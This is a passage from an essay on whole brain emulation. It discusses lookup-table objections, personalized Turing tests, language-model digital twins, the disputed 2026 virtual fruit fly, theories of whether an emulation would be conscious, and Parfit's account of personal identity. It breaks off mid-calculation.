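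Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That is a good answer to anyone who defines intelligence by behaviour. But McDermott reports Copeland and Proudfoot's point that Alan Turing, the mathematician who proposed conversation as a test of machines, needed the test to work only in the actual world. Someone testing an emulation also needs it to work only there, and can be sure that no such list is producing the answers.

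A list of every possible reply would be too large to exist, but this doesn't rule out other systems that behave just like a person. Such a system would have to work out most of its replies, though not necessarily the way a brain does. Language models hold long conversations without storing every possible reply, and nobody built them by copying a brain.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a paper replying to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour is enough to show that it lacks intelligence, without considering its inner processing. This may be true of any list of replies that people could actually write, but it is harder to see how it could be true of a complete list, which by definition contains a sensible reply to everything.

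McDermott instead attacks step 4. Suppose someone has an accurate computer model of Aunt Bertha. Without a team having to imagine her replies, an automatic procedure could turn the model into the list by working out in advance what it would say at every point, much as programmers speed up software by storing results they expect to need. McDermott argues that the list is then an optimised version of the model, and that we should credit it with any mental states we credit to the model.

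This answers the objection that the machine's wit belongs to the people who wrote its replies, but the case against the machine never depended on that objection. Block says in a note that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by cosmic accident, because its processing is so elementary. Optimising a program can also remove the process we are interested in. A printed table of square roots, for example, gives the right answers but contains no method for finding them. If any thinking went into the list of replies, it happened while the procedure was running Bertha's model, and looking up a line later doesn't repeat it.

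The machine also shows a weakness in the formal definition of emulation, which requires a model's update rule to match the original's after a one-to-one relabelling of states. Let the machine's state be the conversation so far. If each possible conversation would leave Bertha's brain in a different state, we can pair each conversation with the brain state it would produce, and the machine's next state will always pair with Bertha's next state. The update rules then match, so a list of canned replies qualifies as an emulation.

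Sandberg and Bostrom partly foresaw this. Their footnote adds that the outputs must not agree merely because of the form of the output function, and in the lookup machine the output function is the whole list. Stating a level of detail excludes the machine more clearly, because the relabelling then has to pair parts with parts, not just whole states with whole states. Bertha's brain state is made up of the states of billions of neurons, each of which depends on the neurons connected to it, while a transcript has no parts that influence one another in this way.

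Block suspects that even a machine that calculated the changing states of all your neurons would not be thinking, though he says he lacks the space to argue for this properly. In a note, he writes that such machines would not be thinking because the causal relations among their states don't mirror those among our mental states. An emulation is meant to mirror those relations, at least if its builders have chosen the right level of detail. A later section discusses whether that would make it conscious.

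### Friends as judges

The most demanding version of criterion 6a is what Sandberg and Bostrom call a personalized Turing test. People who know Anna exchange messages with her and with her emulation, and the emulation passes if they can't tell which is which.

This is much harder than passing as an unspecified person, because Anna's friends can ask about a holiday they shared or make a joke that only she would understand. McDermott, whose Aunt Bertha example only has to sound like somebody's aunt, doubts that anyone will ever simulate a particular person well enough to fool close friends. Passing would be good evidence that the system has a lot of Anna's knowledge and manner, including things she never wrote down. But it would not show how the system produced its replies, and the test covers only the situations that the judges raise.

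Anna's friends can't reliably judge answers about unfamiliar situations because they don't know what she would do in them. If they ask whether she would report her brother for fraud, she might surprise them, and they would accept either answer if the reasons sounded like hers.

Suppose Anna's friends correctly predict 60% of her choices in situations new to them, and a system that answers like a typical woman of her age matches their predictions 55% of the time. To have an 80% chance of telling the two apart at the 5% significance level, the friends would need to ask Anna and the system about 1,500 questions each. A single question about a holiday they took with Anna might expose the system immediately. The friends' test is therefore strongest when they ask about their shared past, but that is also the easiest part to reproduce from letters and photographs.

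Friends may also be too easily convinced. Block recalls ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by detecting key words such as "father" and returning stock questions. Its author's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. A widower who badly wants his wife back is likely to judge an emulation of her less strictly than a stranger would.

Failing the test would also be weak evidence that an emulation is inaccurate. An accurate emulation of Anna that had just woken without its familiar body might write nothing like her, and Anna herself might puzzle her friends after a year in prison.

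Repeated answers don't reliably distinguish a lookup machine from an emulation either. McDermott notes that judges could expose the lookup machine by comparing their conversations with it, because it uses the same table for all of them. But an emulation restarted from the same state, with the same inputs and simulated noise, would also repeat itself word for word.

A better test would compare the emulation's choices with those Anna made, in situations that neither her friends nor her records could have supplied. It would also need to last longer than a conversation. Zanichelli and colleagues grade a model's observable behaviour partly by whether it handles circumstances outside its data, and partly by how long it can keep learning, from seconds to years. A friend can observe little of either by exchanging messages for an afternoon.

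### Models built from records

One might try to copy a person without scanning her brain by training a language model on her diary, an example Zanichelli and colleagues use. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text, so it can imitate her style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent a plausible one. An emulation would retrieve the memory from the trace it left in the brain, or report that there was none.

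People also invent memories, so the contrast is a little too simple. If Anna sincerely remembers a birthday party that never took place, a good emulation of her will remember it too. The difference is that the emulation repeats Anna's own false memory, while the language model makes up one she never had. Training the model to answer "I don't remember" more often would hide this difference without removing it, because the model would then give that answer about things Anna remembers well.

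Zanichelli and colleagues blame an information bottleneck. If Anna wrote 300 words a day for thirty years, her diary would have about 3.3 million words, or about 4 megabytes at ten bits per word. The team's lower estimate for a human-scale brain model is 1,000 terabytes, some 240 million times as much. Much of that extra data may have nothing to do with who Anna is. A language model already contains a great deal of information about people in general, so the diary only has to supply what sets her apart. But the diary can't supply information about experiences that didn't affect anything she wrote.

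The philosopher David Chalmers has discussed a more ambitious use of records, which he calls reconstructive uploading. A future intelligence far greater than ours would use a person's writings, recordings and medical scans, along with other people's memories of them, to reconstruct that person's mind.

Unlike the diary model, the result might work internally like a human brain, but it would still be unclear whose brain it was. Many different brains could have produced the same records, just as many settings of a network's neurons are compatible with the same wiring. The builder would have to choose among them, and would end up with a working model of someone Anna might have been. Any part of its childhood missing from the records would be as fictional as the childhood the language model generates, though it would remember that part the way people remember their own childhoods.

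Researchers have begun to measure how well language models copy individuals, and they call the copies digital twins. In 2024, Park and colleagues made twins of over 1,000 people from transcripts of two-hour interviews, then compared the twins' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, with the people's own. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) gives the twins' relative accuracy as 85%, which is their accuracy divided by people's accuracy in repeating their own answers. If people repeated 80% of their answers, the twins would have matched 68%.

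Dividing in this way is fair, since a copy of Anna shouldn't be expected to be more consistent than she is. But the figure doesn't show how much the interviews contributed. If nine people in ten give the same answer to a question, a program that always gives that answer will be right 90% of the time without any information about the individuals.

The 2025 study compared each twin, a language model given one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, with a baseline, the same model without those answers. Across 19 preregistered studies, it measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the baseline, and their answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with those of the people they copied.

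With a correlation of 0.20, the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people (0.20² = 0.04). People's own answers change from one week to the next, so the highest possible correlation is below 1, but it is surely well above 0.20 for most attitudes. Twins can therefore have high average accuracy while missing most of what distinguishes one person from another. This evidence comes from current language models given a few hundred answers per person, and a model given Anna's complete correspondence might do much better.

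*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) correlates twins with their humans on tasks that reveal common reasoning errors. It also examines whether the twins' answers to a standard personality questionnaire are related to one another in the same pattern as the humans' answers. This second test is useful because a twin might get the right score for shyness from the wrong combination of answers. The researchers also recalibrate the twins' personality scores against human scores. Recalibration can correct the group's average and spread, but because it adjusts every twin's score along the same scale, it can't make a shy person's twin shyer relative to the other twins. Even a perfect match in the pattern of answers would show only that the twins' outputs match those of their humans.

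### The virtual fly

The dispute over the virtual fly of March 2026 shows how easily a viewer can mistake the source of lifelike behaviour. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the company combined existing models of a fly's brain and body in a loop. Events in the virtual world activate particular sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons on the antennae. The Berkeley brain model then calculates how activity spreads through its wiring, and software turns the activity of a few chosen output neurons into commands for the body. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the loop repeats. The company warns that this update rate may be too slow for some behaviours.

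The developers picked the output neurons by hand from published research. DNa01 and DNa02 steer, oDN1 sets the forward speed, and the motor neuron MN9 triggers feeding. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the rest of the body. The developers also set by hand how strongly a given firing rate turns the body.

Controllers already trained to imitate real flies coordinate the virtual body's 87 joints, so none of these neurons moves a leg directly. Eon Systems compares the arrangement to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. A second brain model, of the visual system, feeds signals into the first, but the company calls these signals "decorative" because they hardly affect what the fly does.

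The public announcement was much bolder than the technical account published two days later. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026), the company's chief executive, called the simulated fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy", while acknowledging that it couldn't form long-term memories. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported a similar claim from a co-founder. The technical account doesn't explain how the 91% was measured, and it says that the work doesn't yet prove that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

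*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that the simulated body produces most of the behaviour. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into steps, and the model contains none of them. Because the controllers can already produce walking and grooming, a three-line script could replace the brain by making the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar and otherwise walk forward. The video would look much the same. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* suggests that even a random signal could look like fly behaviour after passing through such a body, much as the worm connectome described earlier produced a fly's walk. It adds that the virtual world may be so simple that only one action is appropriate at each moment.

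These objections show that the video is poor evidence for the brain model, but not that the model does nothing. The best evidence for it is still the earlier experiments on living flies, which needed no virtual body. The company could test what the wiring contributes by running the same body with the script alone, and then with the connections scrambled. The most revealing cases would be those where the script's author has to guess what a fly would do, such as when it meets dust and sugar together. If the real wiring predicted what living flies do and the other two versions did not, that would show that the wiring contributes to the behaviour.

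The Carboncopies Foundation also wants tests of the brain's internal activity. Flies have a group of neurons that acts as a compass, tracking which way the fly is facing, so an emulated fly should have a working compass too. A script that guided the fly to the food every time but had no such compass would fail this test.

Andregg told The Verge that he sees different levels of uploading rather than a binary. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* quotes his remarks and replies that, by that standard, the Berkeley model would have been a partial upload before the company worked on it, as would any model that used real wiring data.

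Andregg is right that emulations come in degrees, since models differ in accuracy and completeness, but there can still be a minimum standard. The report by Zanichelli and colleagues requires a minimal brain emulation to include diverse cell types, and one of its co-authors, Philip Shiu, worked on the virtual fly. The Berkeley model falls short of this standard because it distinguishes only cells that excite from cells that inhibit. The claim "We've uploaded a fruit fly" also doesn't sound like a claim about degrees.

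### Replacing larger and larger pieces

The virtual fly already combines the two kinds of model. Its brain follows a fly's wiring, while trained controllers replace its nerve cord. Engineers could replace parts of an emulation of Anna in the same way, starting with one neuron.

Replacing one model neuron with a trained network that fires at the same moments, like the one described earlier, would hardly matter. Builders could then replace the others one by one, until all 86 billion had been replaced. If each network responded and learnt as its neuron did, the result would still emulate the brain at the level of neurons, because every signal between cells would remain.

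Replacing larger pieces of the brain preserves less of what happens inside it. If a single trained network replaces a whole region, as Berger's equations were meant to do for part of the hippocampus, the signals entering and leaving the region may be right, but the signals between its neurons are gone. If builders keep merging neighbouring pieces, one network eventually replaces the entire brain, receiving Anna's sensations and producing her movements. Nothing inside that network has to correspond to anything in her head. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly that already works this way. A network trained on the movements of real flies controls its walking and flight, without any model of a fly's brain.

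Larger pieces are also harder to copy accurately. A region with a million input fibres, each either firing or silent, can receive 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰, different patterns in a single millisecond. A single neuron also has far too many possible input patterns to test them all, but a detailed model of the neuron can supply the training data. Getting equivalent data for a region would take an emulation of all its neurons, which builders could then use to train a replacement that needs less computation. Without that emulation, they would have to rely on recordings, which mostly cover ordinary days and give little idea of how the region would change over the next ten years.

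At each merger, the model stops being an emulation at one level of detail but may remain one at a coarser level. After the last merger, no coarser level is left and the model is purely a simulation. Even before then, the model no longer emulates any mental process that falls entirely inside one piece. For example, if a single network takes in the question "Where did you get married?" and returns the answer, the model no longer emulates Anna's remembering, even if it gets the town right.

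Which of a person's mental processes are lost therefore depends on which parts of the system are replaced. If a trained network replaced Anna's retinas, it would take over the first stage of her vision, but the emulated brain would still handle her memories and decisions, much as a cochlear implant leaves a patient's thoughts unchanged. Another model might reproduce Anna's visual processing but make every decision with a program trained to predict what she would choose.

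## Whether the emulation would be conscious

Even if an emulation reproduced every process in Anna's brain that affects her behaviour, her family might still wonder whether it feels anything. A system is conscious, in the sense used here, if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is for a person who feels a toothache or smells coffee. Criterion 6b requires an emulation to have the same kinds of experience as the original brain.

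Many people think a human mind must have experiences, because much of what we value in our own minds is felt. If an emulation complains of toothache but feels no pain, it has a fault to fix, but nobody is suffering. Others use "mind" for anything that believes, remembers and plans, and would call the emulation a mind whether or not it was conscious.

According to some theories of consciousness, a sufficiently detailed and accurate emulation of a brain would be conscious whatever machine ran it. Other theories require a particular kind of hardware, so improving the software would not make an emulation conscious if it ran on the wrong machine.

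### Replacing a brain with chips

The best-known case for the first view is in Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.) Under his principle of organizational invariance, any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious one, at a fine enough grain, has the same experiences. A functional organisation consists of a number of parts, the possible states of each part, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on inputs, whatever the parts are made of. Chalmers proposes the principle as a law of nature, not a definition of experience, so people who reject functionalism can still accept it.

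His first argument starts by supposing that the principle is false.

1. Suppose a silicon copy of Anna's brain has the same functional organisation but no experience.
2. Surgeons could in principle turn Anna's brain into that copy by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that responds exactly as the neuron did. Her organisation, and therefore her behaviour, would stay the same throughout.
3. Somewhere along the way, her experience must either stop abruptly or fade.
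4. If it stops abruptly, replacing a single neuron can turn vivid experience into none. No known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump.
5. If it fades, a patient halfway along sees faint pink where Anna saw bright red. Yet the patient says and believes that the red is bright, because the processes behind her beliefs haven't changed. She is rational, attentive and wrong about nearly everything she experiences.
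6. Both outcomes are very implausible, so the silicon copy is probably conscious.

The philosopher John Searle imagined a different outcome, in which the patient realises that she is going blind but hears her own voice say that she sees a red object. Chalmers replies that she could not have this realisation, because it and any panic or amazement would need some process to carry them, and every process in her head is running as it did before.

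The second argument, dancing qualia, concerns copies that are conscious but experience things differently. Suppose Anna sees an apple as red and her silicon copy sees it as blue. If her brain is replaced in ten stages, the apple must look noticeably different between at least two neighbouring stages, because ten unnoticeable steps can't lead from red to blue. Surgeons install chips for the tenth of the brain that differs between those stages beside Anna's own tissue, with a switch between the two. As they flip the switch, the colour she sees changes back and forth while she stares at the apple, but she notices nothing because her organisation stays the same.

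Chalmers admits some loopholes in his argument. A very slight difference in colour might go unnoticed, and surgeons can't swap circuits between brains that run at different speeds. The second loophole could matter because early emulations may well run slowly. He replies that one could run the experiment on a speeded-up version of the slow system, which leaves only the possibility that speed by itself alters experience.

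### How fine the grain must be

Chalmers calls a grain "fine enough" if it determines a system's behavioural capacities and dispositions. He thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough for the brain, and that a coarser level might be too.

But people have many dispositions. Anna would learn Portuguese if she moved to Lisbon, slur her words after a bottle of wine and fall silent under an anaesthetic. A spiking network with frozen synapses can't learn Portuguese, and one that doesn't represent receptors can't get drunk as she does. If all these dispositions count, the emulation may need to be as detailed as level 6, which includes the brain's chemistry. If only her responses to sights, sounds and touch count, level 4 with a good learning rule might be enough. The principle leaves open which dispositions count, so builders would have to rely on experiments like those described earlier,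 in which researchers leave out a detail and see what changes.

No real emulation will match the original exactly, and the principle doesn't cover inexact matches. But it would be odd if tiny errors abolished experience, for the same reason it would be odd if replacing one neuron did. Chalmers also accepts that experience can fade when functioning fades with it, as when someone falls asleep. A lossy emulation might have duller colour vision than Anna, but it should then be worse at telling shades apart, which a test could detect. On this view, the functional tests that Linssen and Koene propose also indirectly test experience.

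Like the formal definition of emulation, the clause lets in Block's lookup machine if we treat Anna's whole brain as a single part. But the replacement story rules the machine out. Chalmers imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people, who gradually take over one another's jobs until one person does all the work, keeping a written record of each component's state. He thinks experience would survive even this. The lookup machine keeps no such records, so no series of replacements that preserves the organisation leads to it.

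A processor that updates stored neurons one at a time does much the same job as that last tiny person. So if Chalmers's argument works, it covers an emulation on an ordinary computer as well as a brain made of separate chips.

### Doubts about the replacement

In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) denies that experience must either stop abruptly or fade. Suppose sculptors replace the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, a speck at a time. At some point there is no fact about whether it is still a bronze, but it never becomes a bronze of somebody else. Similarly, halfway through the operation there may be no fact about whether Anna's chips and neurons amount to a brain. If consciousness is a kind of brain activity, much as water is H₂O, there would then be no fact about whether she has her vivid experience of red, but she would definitely not have a faint pink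 one. So at no stage is she both clearly conscious and clearly mistaken about her experience.

This reply needs two controversial assumptions. One is that consciousness can have borderline cases, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to believe. Mogensen answers that since life evolved gradually from single cells, a sharp boundary between conscious and non-conscious beings would be stranger than borderline cases. The other is that experience belongs to the pattern of activity as a whole. If surgeons replaced all the visual neurons first, one might expect Anna to keep her hearing and lose her sight while insisting that she could see. Avoiding this result requires that the remaining neurons support experience only as parts of the whole pattern. Mogensen shows that someone who ties experience to living tissue can answer Chalmers consistently, but does not show that their view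 is correct.

Other critics attack the argument's assumptions about error and sudden change. Some blind patients sincerely deny that they are blind, a condition called Anton syndrome. Chalmers says their reasoning is impaired, while the halfway patient's is not. Block objects, as Mogensen reports, that her introspection is plainly misfiring, and that calling her healthy because her organisation is normal assumes what Chalmers has to prove. Mogensen also describes a proposal by Sebastián and Martínez (2024), who let *H* be the vividness of experience and let *L* correspond to the number of active neurons:

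dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

As *L* falls to −¼, the steady level of vividness drops to about 0.7. Below −¼ the only steady level is zero, so losing one more neuron extinguishes experience even though the underlying law has no jump in it. But nobody has given a reason to think that vividness obeys this equation, and even if it does, vividness still passes through every value between 0.7 and zero as it falls.

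A more basic objection is that the chips are impossible. Mogensen cites the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao for the view that perhaps only neurons, glia and the like could have a brain's fine-grained organisation. Chalmers says this wouldn't refute his principle, which only concerns systems that share that organisation. That's correct, but if Godfrey-Smith and Cao are right, the principle is useless to anyone hoping to be emulated.

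The biologist Johannes Jaeger makes the same objection in *The Cyborg Myth* (2026). He argues that a ship's planks have a fixed job, but a neuron's role depends on its history and surroundings, so nobody can list everything it might do and build a chip to match. He also accuses Chalmers of assuming that neurons communicate only by spikes. That criticism is fair for spiking-network emulations but not for Chalmers, whose chips also take in chemical ions and who says he would replace the glia too if they matter. Jaeger adds that surgeons can't pause a brain while they change its parts, because any interruption would be lethal. However, the cooled surgical patients described earlier survive a complete pause in the brain's electrical activity.

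Jaeger challenges his opponents to prove him wrong by replacing neurons with chips. The experiment would settle whether the chips can do a neuron's job, but not whether the patient still feels anything, because, as Chalmers points out, we already know what a patient with the same organisation would report.

### Integrated information theory

According to integrated information theory (IIT), whether an emulation is conscious depends on the physical machine running it, which need not be alive. The theory's supporters start from what they take to be the essential features of any experience, such as unity, and ask what a physical system must be like to have them. They conclude that the system's parts must constrain one another so that the whole has causal power over itself that the separate parts lack. They represent these constraints mathematically as a cause-effect structure, and measure how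 much of it there is with a number, Φ. The structure is supposed to determine both whether the system has an experience and what that experience is like. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that even a neuron that isn't firing contributes to this structure, because it could have fired.

According to integrated information theory, systems that do the same thing can differ completely in experience. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) compares three small networks that respond identically to inputs and pass through equivalent sequences of internal states. The first forms a single whole of three units with a Φ of 21.01, in the theory's own units. The second, wired differently, has a simpler structure. The third has no feedback connections, so according to the theory it can't be conscious.

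Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, extended the comparison to computers. They designed a basic stored-program computer that simulates a simple system of on/off units with full functional equivalence and is built from the same kind of units. They then worked out the cause-effect structure of each physical system. The computer did not have the same structure as the system it simulated, whatever that system did.

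Suppose a brain has two units, A and B, and A acts on B directly. In a computer emulating that brain, one memory cell holds A's value, and the processor fetches the value, calculates and writes the result into B's cell. A's cell is connected no more closely to B's than to any other, and the same circuits could later simulate a thunderstorm. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) explains that each transistor depends on only a tiny part of the machine. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) concludes that a computer would probably break down into many causally separate fragments, whatever software it ran. It adds that a silicon brain with a causal structure very like a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are.

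If IIT is true, better scanning and finer detail can't make an emulation on an ordinary computer conscious. But Findlay and colleagues' result is a calculation within the theory, so it gives us no reason to accept the theory.

IIT also has its own problem with fading qualia. Suppose a silicon brain has one chip per neuron and the right causal structure, and the chips' work is gradually transferred to a central processor. The brain's behaviour never changes, but according to IIT, the rich experience it had at the start is gone by the end. That experience must therefore either vanish suddenly or fade while the subject keeps saying that nothing has changed.

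### The unfolding argument

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued that theories like IIT are either false or untestable. Their argument relies on the fact that one can unfold a network with feedback connections by making a copy of it for each time step and wiring the copies in a row, so that each passes its activity only to the next. The unfolded network has no feedback but gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Unfolding one hour of a human brain in millisecond steps would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ model neurons (86 billion × 3.6 million), which is wholly impractical but possible in principle.

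Scientists learn about consciousness from what people say and do, and the two networks would produce the same reports and behavior in every experiment. Yet IIT implies that the unfolded network can't be conscious, while the other may be. No experiment that relies on reports and behavior could support that difference, and if we accept the unfolded network's reports as we would a person's, IIT is wrong.

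IIT's supporters reply that consciousness depends on what a system is, not on what it does. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) holds that the outcome of the dispute over functional equivalence will depend on how well each theory explains human consciousness. Researchers would test theories on people, whose reports we have reason to trust, and then apply the most successful theory to machines. Scientists often extend tested theories to cases they can't examine directly, as when they rely on laboratory physics for conclusions about the centre of the sun.

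This answers the charge that the theory is untestable, but the evidence from people may not apply to computers. When someone falls into dreamless sleep, her brain's causal structure and functional organisation change together, so the loss of experience doesn't show which of the two experience depends on.

The unfolding argument also threatens more than IIT. If differences in internal workings count only when they show in behaviour, we have no scientific grounds for treating Block's lookup machine differently from Anna. Someone who thinks emulation is better than mere simulation should therefore hesitate to use the argument.

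### Living matter

According to biological views, a computer cannot be conscious because it isn't alive. Searle held that brains produce consciousness through causal powers that a program lacks, and that simulating a brain doesn't produce thought, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet. The standard reply, given by a commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, is that a simulated calculator really does add. Both comparisons are sound, but neither helps us decide whether experience is more like rain or like addition.

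Godfrey-Smith makes the biological view more specific by tying minds to metabolism, the chemistry by which cells use energy to keep themselves going. The neuroscientist Anil Seth takes a related position in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), where he argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks artificial consciousness is unlikely on current trajectories but more plausible as machines become more brain-like or life-like.

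Metabolism could matter to whether an emulation is conscious in two ways. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious* attributes to Seth the point that some neurons interact with metabolism, so a complete simulation of the brain would have to include it. If metabolism matters only because it affects what neurons do, builders can model it, at roughly level 6. If experience requires real metabolism, modeling it at any level won't be enough, because a simulated cell doesn't metabolize anything. Only the second claim rules out a conscious emulation on an ordinary computer, and it needs a separate argument. Kleiner adds in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things.

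Jaeger offers such an argument. He thinks uploading rests on what the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead called the fallacy of misplaced concreteness, or treating an abstraction as the thing itself. A pattern of computation is something scientists abstract from a living brain, so running it elsewhere would be like moving into a map. A living cell also makes itself. Its enzymes build protein chains, which fold properly only in the right chemical surroundings, and proteins in the cell's membrane maintain those surroundings. But a computer's software doesn't build its hardware, and people impose the functions of both from outside. Jaeger concludes that no simulation can capture everything a cell might do, and that machines whose software and hardware are separate in this way can't be sentient.

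The description of cells is a good reason to expect emulation to be hard, but it is a much weaker argument about experience, because Jaeger doesn't explain why a system must make its own parts in order to feel pain. The noise standard described earlier also doesn't require an emulation to capture everything Anna's cells might ever do. Brains behave fairly consistently even though their cells are unpredictable. The charge of confusing map and territory also assumes that experience isn't itself a pattern. If it is, an emulation could reproduce it, just as a copy of a poem is still the poem.

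### Experience and motivation

Even someone who cares only about what emulations can do might need them to be conscious. In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum (2022) asks whether copying a person's connectome would reproduce their psychology. He finds that two leading theories of consciousness suit emulation well because both are functional and so allow for consciousness in silicon. On the global workspace theory, a mental state is conscious if it is available to many other processes, such as speech and reasoning. On the higher-order thought theory, it is conscious if the person has a thought about it.

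The third theory he considers, which Block defends, makes consciousness depend on the brain's specific biology, including its conversion between electrical and chemical signals. Part of the evidence is an experiment by George Sperling. People briefly saw three rows of four letters and felt that they had seen them all, but could report only three or four. When a cue indicated one row after the letters had vanished, they could report three or four letters from that row. Block infers that people experience more than they can access, and therefore that experience isn't the same thing as access.

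Philosophers and psychologists dispute this inference. Each letter was available until the cue arrived, even if all twelve weren't available together. If Block is right, some functional theories are wrong, but experience need not depend on chemistry. The extra experience might depend on activity among visual neurons, which a neuron-level emulation would copy.

Mandelbaum's other evidence is that neuromodulators can change what a neuron does without changing its connections. He argues that either the functions that matter lie below the level of neurons, so emulation needs far more detail than its supporters hope, or biology itself matters and the project is in doubt. He then argues that wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so emulations without feelings might have no desires. Perhaps they would have no beliefs either, since part of a belief's role is to combine with desires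 to produce action. Such emulations would be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to motivate.

Hanson replied in the blog post *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*. He agrees that we can't tell whether emulations would be conscious and that more detail means more work, but says everyone in the field has long known both. He rejects the claim about motivation because an emulation by definition has the same input-output behaviour as the original brain. He argues that employers could therefore hire, train and pay it as they would the person, since they have never needed to know whether their workers' motives are real.

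A commenter who had been Mandelbaum's doctoral student called this a straw man and restated the argument:

1. If experience overflows access, the connectome alone doesn't determine experience.
2. There is good evidence that it does overflow.
3. So the connectome alone doesn't determine experience.
4. The attractions and aversions that motivate people require the right experiences.
5. So an emulation of the connectome alone would lack those motives.

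On this reading, the emulation would behave differently from the person. The commenter points to Mandelbaum's question about whether your connectome could duplicate you if it were "a sickly sloth" while you were full of energy. (The commenter also thinks the argument probably fails.)

The commenter is right about the sloth, but Hanson's reading has some basis too, because Mandelbaum at one point supposes that the biological theory is true only of experience and asks whether the connectome could capture the rest of cognition. A model with only the connectome might well be listless, like the Parkinson's patients described earlier, and the remedy is to model neuromodulation. But if an emulation works long hours and complains when its pay is cut, we can't say that nobody knows how to motivate it, even if we deny that it really wants the money.

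### Three systems compared

Suppose there are three emulations of Anna, each accurate at its own level of detail. The first models every molecule and runs on an ordinary computer. The second is a spiking network on the same computer. The third runs on brain-like hardware, with a separate physical circuit for each neuron and a physical connection for each synapse.

| Position | Every molecule, ordinary computer | Spiking network, ordinary computer | Brain-like hardware |
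|---|---|---|---|
| Organizational invariance | Conscious | Conscious like Anna if spikes and synapses fix her behaviour | Same condition as for the spiking network |
| Global workspace or higher-order thought | Conscious | Conscious if it has the workspace or the higher-order thoughts | Same condition as for the spiking network |
| Functionalism below the neuron | Conscious | Probably not, or not as Anna is | Only if the circuits also do the work of the chemistry |
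| Integrated information theory | Not conscious as a whole | Not conscious as a whole | Conscious if its causal structure is close enough to the brain's |
| Biological views | Not conscious | Not conscious | Not conscious unless the hardware is in some relevant sense alive |

Making the software more detailed makes consciousness more likely only under the functional theories. Someone unsure which position is right might therefore prefer brain-like hardware, on which an emulation could be conscious according to IIT and would be no less likely to be conscious according to most of the other positions. But some existing brain-inspired chips save space by sharing one circuit among hundreds of model neurons, which under IIT brings back much of the problem with ordinary computers.

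## How much must be preserved to remain the same person

Even if an emulation of Anna is conscious, it might be somebody else. Some people think even a perfect copy would be somebody else, and the biostasis practitioners whom McKenzie and colleagues surveyed were divided about this. But suppose a perfect emulation would be Anna. A real one will have lost some of her memories and altered some of her traits. How much could it lose and still be her?

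People use "the same person" to mean either that someone hasn't changed or that they are still the same individual. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gives the example of a white billiard ball that is painted red, which looks different but is still the same ball. When friends say that Anna hasn't been the same person since her promotion, they mean that she has changed, not that she has died and been replaced by a stranger. On some theories, though, a person who changed enough would cease to exist, and someone else would take their place.

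### Connectedness and continuity

In the seventeenth century, John Locke proposed that a person today is the same person as whoever had the experiences she now remembers. This implies that nobody can forget anything they did. Parfit points out that he couldn't remember putting on his shirt that morning, though he had obviously done so. He repairs the theory by counting psychological links other than memory and by letting the links form chains.

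A direct psychological connection holds between an experience and a later memory of it, or between an intention and the act that carries it out. It also holds when a belief, desire or character trait persists. Parfit uses these connections to define three terms:

- **Connectedness** is the holding of direct connections. It comes in degrees, since there might be several thousand connections between Anna today and Anna yesterday, or only one.
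- **Strong connectedness** requires enough direct connections over any given day. Parfit sets the threshold at half as many as nearly everyone actually has from each day to the next.
- **Continuity** is the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

Under Derek Parfit's psychological criterion, someone today is the same person as someone in the past if the two are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and it has not branched to produce two successors.

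The cause matters for an emulation that contains guesses. The narrowest version of the criterion requires the normal cause, which includes the survival of the brain, so no emulation could pass. A wider version allows any reliable cause, such as an accurate scan, but even then builders can't create a connection by guessing correctly. If the scan doesn't reveal how Anna feels about dogs, they might give the emulation an average person's fondness for them. Even if this matches how Anna felt, the emulation's fondness doesn't come from hers.

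Suppose that nearly everyone keeps at least 10,000 direct connections from one day to the next, and that Anna keeps exactly that many. The threshold for strong connectedness is then 5,000. A transfer that keeps 70% of her connections leaves 7,000, so the emulation is strongly connected to her.

Now suppose that her builders later convert the emulation into a new kind of model. (Copying the software unchanged would lose nothing.) This second transfer also keeps 70%, and its losses are independent of the first. The new emulation is strongly connected to the old one, but the number of its connections to Anna is only

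0.7 × 0.7 × 10,000 = 4,900

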